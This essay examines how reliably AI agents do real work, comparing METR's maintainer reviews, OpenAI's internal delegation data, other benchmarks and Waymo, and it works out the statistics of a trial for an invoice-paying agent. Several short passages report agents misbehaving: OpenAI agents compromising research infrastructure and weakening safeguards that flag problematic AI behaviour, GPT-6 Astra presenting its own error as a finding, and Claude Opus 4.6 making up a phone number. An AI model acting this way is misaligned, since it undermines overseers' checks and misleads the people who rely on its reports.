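METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, about as expected from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

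Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. A developer who was going to read the code anyway might still save time, but a company that let the agent add code unattended would have accepted four substandard changes.

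Four changes are a very small sample, and even if half of all such changes were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance of four rejections in a row. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they didn't run these projects themselves. The forum version of METR's update included a warning not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

METR (2026) corrected most of these weaknesses in a larger comparison. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people.

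The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, rejecting about 15 changes that their own projects had adopted. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the agents' results to match, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

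The adjustment makes a large difference. Without it, the gap is 35 points. METR's counts for each model imply that the agents passed the tests in about 56% of attempts and that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing patches. The maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because human developers usually revise their work after review, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback.

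Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The difference matters for unattended work because clumsy code does harm gradually, while a bug that the tests miss can do harm the same day. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't pass review. The comparison was lenient in one way, since METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the patches that had passed in 2025.

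In this sample, the automatic tests seem to have rejected valid repairs much less often than they accepted faulty ones. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid repair for only one of the bugs.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates did. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference. Models can also improve without having many more patches accepted. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems.

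### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on agents' success at real work, most recently in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates how long each task would take a person and what share of tasks the agents completed without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

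The type of work makes a large difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Agents may have completed some of the other 75% with a person's help, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by describing the second result as failing 75% of the time.

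OpenAI used an AI system to judge these outcomes rather than checking them all by hand. According to its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), this "agentic classifier" looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. OpenAI updated the method in November, so the details may have changed, but leaving out uncertain tasks could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed on 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks. The success rate on all 100 could then be anywhere from about 37% to 57%.

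Changes in what researchers delegate could also raise the success rate. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring makes up a quarter of the work, the overall success rate is 38.5%. If researchers see that monitoring goes well and delegate more of it, until it makes up three-quarters of the work, the rate rises to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. That 27-point rise is larger than either increase OpenAI reported.

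Such an extreme shift is unlikely, and the bias could also run the other way. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. In September, OpenAI saw researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of this effect, but four-hour tasks still range from routine work to work that requires difficult judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) therefore lists stronger models and better delegation as two possible causes of the increase. The success rate probably wouldn't have doubled in seven months without better models, but we can't tell from the data how much of the rise they account for.

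OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents valuable at these success rates. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. A researcher can run several agents at once, discard what fails and correct what nearly works. A firm that lets an agent pay invoices unattended can't catch errors this way, so the same 46% success rate that may work very well for OpenAI could be disastrous for the firm.

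An agent that completes a task without intervention has also not necessarily worked unattended, since the researcher may have watched it throughout or may read the result before using it. Success rates also don't count damage that the agent does along the way. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can do this kind of damage and still complete its assigned task, and a test that resets everything after each run may miss it.

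In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure includes changes where a developer only asked for a clearer variable name as well as those where a developer rewrote half the code, so it doesn't mean that agents would have failed 88% of the time on their own. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's figure to show which company has the better agents, because OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded without human involvement.

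### Real work that every model attempts

When every model gets the same real tasks, changes in delegation can't affect the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the outputs by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all the models' outputs.

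Some of the failures would be hard for an automatic test to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed it. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by searching the wrong folder for delivery notes and reporting that a supplier had failed to deliver.

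Current models are somewhat better at Epoch's work as a whole than their results on its tasks indicate. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers remove each task once models can do it, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, according to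 a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article. If Anthropic used the same set, the number of projects on which the best agent succeeded rose from six to about 99.

According to the same comment, about 46% of failures in 2025 involved work that fell below professional standards, and 36% involved work that was incomplete or had defects such as unusable files. These faults resemble those METR's reviewers found in code that passed its tests. Models have since become much better at producing finished work that must meet a professional standard, so progress isn't limited to automatically graded tasks.

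A 41.3% success rate is still far too low for a business that sends the results to clients without checking them. The index also scores only the finished work, so an agent that produces a good animation passes even if it would have deleted the client's original files in a real job.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam thinks the internal data show that the usual charts of AI progress are badly misleading. The 80% time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios rise to 133 and 177 with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September instead of the models each company used. Naam attributes much of the gap to the kind of task that benchmarks favour, and argues that the gap is widening.

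OpenAI's published success rates are enough to check the internal side of this comparison. The table below applies METR's curve to them, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

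The October result matches the 16 minutes that Faisal gives for OpenAI's internal 80% horizon. But an agent's 46% success rate on three-hour tasks is little direct evidence of the task length at which it would reach 80%. The calculation finds that length by extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. METR is wary of its own 80% horizons for a similar reason.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, which supports Naam's claim of slow progress, but its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The gap has widened at both levels, but much faster at 80%.

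One of Naam's three objections to the argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and is used for the benchmark side of the comparison, may not be the right measure. This objection has some merit. Naam estimates the best model's 80% horizon for September at 26.7 hours, almost the same as the longest 50% horizon that METR measured in November. Since an 80% horizon should be much shorter than a 50% one, the estimate is probably far too high.

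The figure of 33 uses a lower estimate of about nine hours, but that may also be too high. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and about 11 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing 27 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of about two and a half to seven hours, which is still 9 to 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

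Another objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a program it has no access to, or to make a flawed idea work. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but real work still includes them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of OpenAI's delegated tasks can't be done as given. No model could then exceed 80% success overall. Counting only the possible tasks would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. The gap with METR's benchmark figures of two and a half to seven hours would shrink to between three and nine times. An 80% horizon can therefore depend heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which has nothing to do with the model.

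The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be converted into a comparable horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests a real lead but not necessarily a horizon twice as long. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing the kind of data that would settle the question.

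OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite, as Newsroom America reports, but people disagree about what the difference means. METR's own results on messier tasks support part of Naam's argument, and Naam credits METR with recognising the gap and trying to improve its tests.

### How much of the gap is about the models

Naam's largest ratios mostly reflect measurement choices. Comparing measured horizons at 50% success, instead of inferred horizons at 80%, reduces the ratio from 133 to about 12. Accounting for impossible tasks and needless interventions would reduce it further. OpenAI's measure doesn't count a task as completed unaided if an impatient researcher steps in, even if the agent would have succeeded anyway, whereas nobody can interrupt in METR's tests. But when researchers delegate only the tasks they expect agents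 to do well, the gap looks smaller than it would across all of OpenAI's work.

The models still account for some of the gap. METR's maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests but didn't fix the bug, and better instructions wouldn't necessarily have helped. GPT-6 Astra treated its own error as a discovery. OpenAI's two results, 79% and 25%, use the same measure of success, so the difference probably isn't all due to how success was counted, although the tasks in the second result may also be longer or more often impossible.

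When documentation is missing or the house style is unfamiliar, an agent's failure may come from the model or from its instructions. A firm can easily test this by adding the project's conventions to the instructions. If the invoice agent still pays the full amount after the manager has told it how to handle disputed discounts, the firm has learned something about the model. If the agent now gets it right, its earlier mistake came from the missing instructions.

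## What kind of trial would settle the question

OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI measured different kinds of work by different standards, so the invoice firm can't combine their results into a failure rate for its own agent. It could run a trial, but it would first have to decide exactly what the trial should show. The National Research Council points out in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to specify which respects and conditions it covers.

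### A claim that a trial could refute

"The agent can be relied on to process invoices" leaves five things open:

- the population of tasks, which could be every invoice the firm receives or only those in euros from known suppliers
- the standard of success, such as the right amount reaching the right account, with a correct entry in the ledger
- the tolerated rate of each grade of harm, from a needless query to a payment that the firm can't recover
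- the supervision allowed, including automatic checks and any cases that the agent may hand to a person
- the human performance to compare with, such as the error rate of the firm's own clerks.

A complete claim might be that, on all the invoices this firm receives from January to June, the agent makes at most one wrong payment in 1,000 and at most one unrecoverable payment in 10,000, hands at most 5% of invoices to a clerk, and makes no more errors than the clerks do. The claim would also specify that a program checks for duplicates and that nobody reviews payments before they are sent. Without the 5% limit, an agent could pass by handing over every invoice. The firm could add clauses for the Princeton team's other dimensions of reliability, such as a minimum success rate when suppliers change the format of their invoices.

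The trial needs a separate limit on violations for each grade of harm. In the safety score from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, four runs with low-harm violations count as much as one with a high-harm violation. This weighting is useful for comparing agents, but a firm wouldn't excuse a large payment to a fraudster because the agent had sent fewer needless queries.

### How many runs the claim needs

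Suppose the agent fails on a share *q* of invoices. If the firm picks *n* invoices independently, the chance that the agent gets them all right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The firm can reject any value of *q* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The smallest value it can reject satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is about −*q*. After *n* runs without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a firm that receives 1,000 invoices a week and has a clerk spend five minutes checking each.

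| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Time to collect the invoices | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | under 2 working days | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3 weeks | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 30 weeks | 2,500 hours |

The limit of one wrong payment in 1,000 is easy to test. Testing the limit of one unrecoverable payment in 10,000 takes more than half a year. To show that the agent would pay €400,000 to a fraudster less than once in a million invoices, the firm would need 3 million invoices handled without that error, or about 58 years' worth. The firm would do better to deny the agent permission to make payments that large.

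Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 invoices fails a tenth as often as a 99.9% claim allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. The firm could run the trial on about 7,750 invoices and allow up to three failures. The same agent would then pass more than 99% of the time, while one that fails once in 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time. The firm has to set both numbers before it starts. If it extends the trial after each failure until the result looks good enough, a bad agent will have more than a 5% chance of passing.

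### Trials of eight-hour tasks

If each run lasts eight hours, 2,995 runs take about 24,000 agent-hours. A hundred agents working in parallel could finish in ten days, but one expert spending an hour on each result would need about a year and a half to grade them. Having people do the same tasks for comparison would take about 12 working years.

To measure time horizons at 99% success, METR would need many very short tasks, which it says are harder to design and to time people on reliably. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of errors. If three tasks in a suite of 228 can't be done as written, even a perfect agent would score below 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but a firm would also need to know how long the 99% horizon is today.

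A 99.9% success rate may be the wrong target for long tasks, because people often fail at them too. Showing that an agent is about as good as people takes far fewer runs. If both succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, about 300 tasks for each would give an 80% chance of showing that the agent's success rate is at most ten points lower. The human runs would take about 2,400 hours, a little over one working year. A trial of this size could show whether agents can do the work, but it would provide little information about rare disasters.

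### What breaks the arithmetic

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every run is an independent draw from the work the agent will do. Running the same task again doesn't meet this condition. METR runs each model six times on 228 tasks, or 1,368 times in all, which looks like plenty to show 99% success. But an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so the later runs add little information about other tasks. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

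$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *ρ* is 0.5, METR's 1,368 runs are worth about 391. If runs of a task always agree, *ρ* is 1 and they are worth 228, so even a perfect score would only show a failure rate below 1.3%.

Invoices cluster in the same way. A supplier that puts its bank details in an unusual place may cause the same error on every invoice it sends. If the firm tests 2,995 invoices, ten from each supplier, and *ρ* is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. Finding no failures would then show a failure rate below 0.55%, not 0.1%.

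Conditions can also change after the trial. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that tests predict reliability only if their inputs match those the software will receive in use, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A trial from January to March might miss annual discounts that suppliers grant in December. Fraudsters might also change their methods once they learn that an agent reads the invoices.

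The count must start again with each new version of the model. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about repairs to ordinary software. An attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than five months after GPT-5.2, so a newer model would have been available before a firm could finish a 30-week trial of GPT-5.2.

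Results from earlier versions are only weak evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that its next product will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five models in a row had passed the firm's trial, the sixth would have a six-in-seven chance of being reliable enough. That might justify shortening the sixth model's trial, but would hardly justify skipping it.

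### Where testing reaches its limit

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before language-model agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

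Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a long period without failures says about the future. If software has run for a time *t* without failing, and nobody has any other grounds for judging it, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

An invoice agent that has worked for three weeks without a mistake therefore has an even chance of lasting another three weeks, and about a one in 18 chance of lasting another year. Stronger prior evidence would improve these odds, but the firm would have to justify it.

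Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as the trial goes on. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the average time between failures grew to 3.7 times its earlier length. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures less often and take longer to find.

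A trial of an invoice agent could still be useful. Butler and Finelli classify software that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as low-reliability, and they think testing can measure reliability at that level. An agent that works around the clock and makes one mistake a week fails about once in 168 hours, so it falls in this category. The one-in-a-million claim about paying fraudsters is much closer to the aviation problem.

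Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Testing a system against the aircraft standard would take over a million years if it receives ten inputs a second and tests run no faster than normal operation. It would take 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. An invoice agent may partly fit this exception, because the firm could run it on years of old invoices in a few days.

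Somebody still has to know the right answer for each invoice. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the doubts had shifted to whether the test environment and the method of judging answers could be trusted. If the firm's graders wrongly marked 1% of correct payments as errors, a perfect agent would appear to make about 30 mistakes in 2,995 invoices. If they missed one real error in ten, the 3/*n* bound would rise by about 11%.

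A firm has to test the whole system it plans to use, even though testing the agent and its safeguards separately might save time. Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and a checking program misses 1% of errors. Multiplying these rates gives one bad payment in 10,000, but the program might miss half of the errors that this agent makes, in which case the rate would be one in 200. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

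### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, far more recorded use than any business agent discussed here. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, a difference much too large to be luck. The comparison has features that a good randomised trial needs, although it isn't one itself. Waymo publishes its human benchmarks and methods before it evaluates the results, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and releases the data so that others can check the calculation.

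The 82% figure applies to particular tasks done under a particular level of supervision. It covers surface streets but not freeways, where the cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. The cars can also get information from remote staff in unusual situations. Waymo combines results from many software versions because each version has too little data on its own. It also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

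In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 cases. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that in November, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, even though Waymo had taken corrective action after the May incidents. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, then paused it nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

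This doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which never covered freeways. The closures also wouldn't have affected an injury count unless somebody got hurt. To estimate how often the cars enter closed roads, Waymo would have to divide the number of times they did so by the number of closures they encountered. Millions of miles on open roads wouldn't help with that estimate. If the cars had met 300 closures and entered none, the rate would probably be below 1%.

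An invoice agent might similarly handle 30,000 ordinary invoices correctly but pay the wrong party when a supplier goes bankrupt and an administrator takes over its accounts. If such a bankruptcy happens twice a year, a trial on the firm's usual invoices may never include one. The firm should add such cases to the trial and report their results separately, because including them in the overall success rate would make them look more common than they are.

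### Studying a few long tasks closely

Researchers can also learn a lot from a single long run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying their logs closely. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In the paper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

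The agent needed help five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. They had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. A grader who checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed both the false number and a sound switch in the app that did nothing.

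One successful attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, and this attempt counts as a success only if the help is allowed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such a result shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions but doesn't show how reliably it does it. Repeating the experiment 2,995 times would cost about $3 million, at about $1,000 per run. Nearly all of that $1,000 was spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

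A close study is therefore best used before a large trial, to find out what could go wrong. The firm could also have people read the logs of every failed run and a random sample of successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues recommend several practices that also suit a large trial, including stating what ability is being tested, rehearsing the setup, recording every intervention and the reason for it, and reporting costs.

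### A trial of the invoice agent

The firm could run its trial like this:

1. It writes down the claim, the number of invoices, the failures it will allow for each grade of harm and the rules for stopping early. It also tries out the setup on invoices that won't count.
2. It assigns each supplier at random to the agent or to the clerks. All of a supplier's invoices go to the same side, because duplicates and disputes connect them. An invoice stays in the results even if it turns out to be unusually hard.
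3. The agent works without review, but the bank holds its payments for a day. A reviewer can stop a payment that would do serious harm. The agent isn't told, and the payment counts as harm done.
4. The firm records every intervention. If a manager takes over an invoice, it counts as a failure to complete the work unattended, even if the agent might have succeeded.
5. Auditors grade the outcomes from bank records, orders and messages without knowing who handled each invoice. The firm includes some invoices with known answers to find out how often the auditors are wrong.

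Random assignment prevents a manager from giving the agent only the easy work. That selection may affect the success rates that OpenAI reports. Blind grading is necessary because people's work also fails review. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

If the clerks get 1% of invoices wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, the firm would need about 4,700 invoices on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take a little over nine weeks, or longer if errors cluster by supplier. Holding the payments protects the firm, but it also prevents the trial from showing how the agent would respond when a supplier complains about a wrong payment.

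In a similar trial of longer work, OpenAI's researchers could list tasks they expect to take a person about eight hours, then assign each at random to a person or an unattended agent. Because they would list the tasks before assigning them, growing trust in agents couldn't change which tasks the agents receive. Experts would grade every result, including those an automatic classifier would have left out as uncertain.

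### Which results should change people's minds

Anyone who thinks models can already work alone should expect agents to do about as well as people on eight-hour tasks chosen in this way. METR's curve gives a more exact prediction: a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and the same slope as the one used above for Claude Opus 4.6, should succeed on about 67% of eight-hour tasks. A result near 67% would be strong evidence that time horizons carry over to real work. A result near 35%, the success rate OpenAI reported for its own four- to eight-hour tasks in October, would suggest that they don't. To test whether agents are improving quickly at unattended work, researchers would have to repeat the trial with later models and equally difficult tasks.

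The Princeton researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on course for 99.9% success. If an agent passed the invoice trial at that level, including the limits on serious harm, they should drop that doubt for this kind of work. A higher success rate alone shouldn't persuade them, because later models could make half as many mistakes in total but just as many unrecoverable payments, the mistakes that matter most to the firm.

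To test the view that reliability comes from the system, the firm would need to vary the model and the safeguards separately. It could randomly assign suppliers to four groups, pairing an older or newer model with either a basic scaffold or one that has automatic checks and limited permissions. Suppose the older model makes 40 wrong payments in 1,000 with the basic scaffold and two with the safeguards, while the newer model makes ten with the basic scaffold and one with the safeguards. Adding the safeguards would then have prevented more errors than upgrading the model, as this view predicts. If the newer model made only one wrong payment in 1,000 with either scaffold, the safeguards would have added little, at least against errors common enough to appear in the trial.
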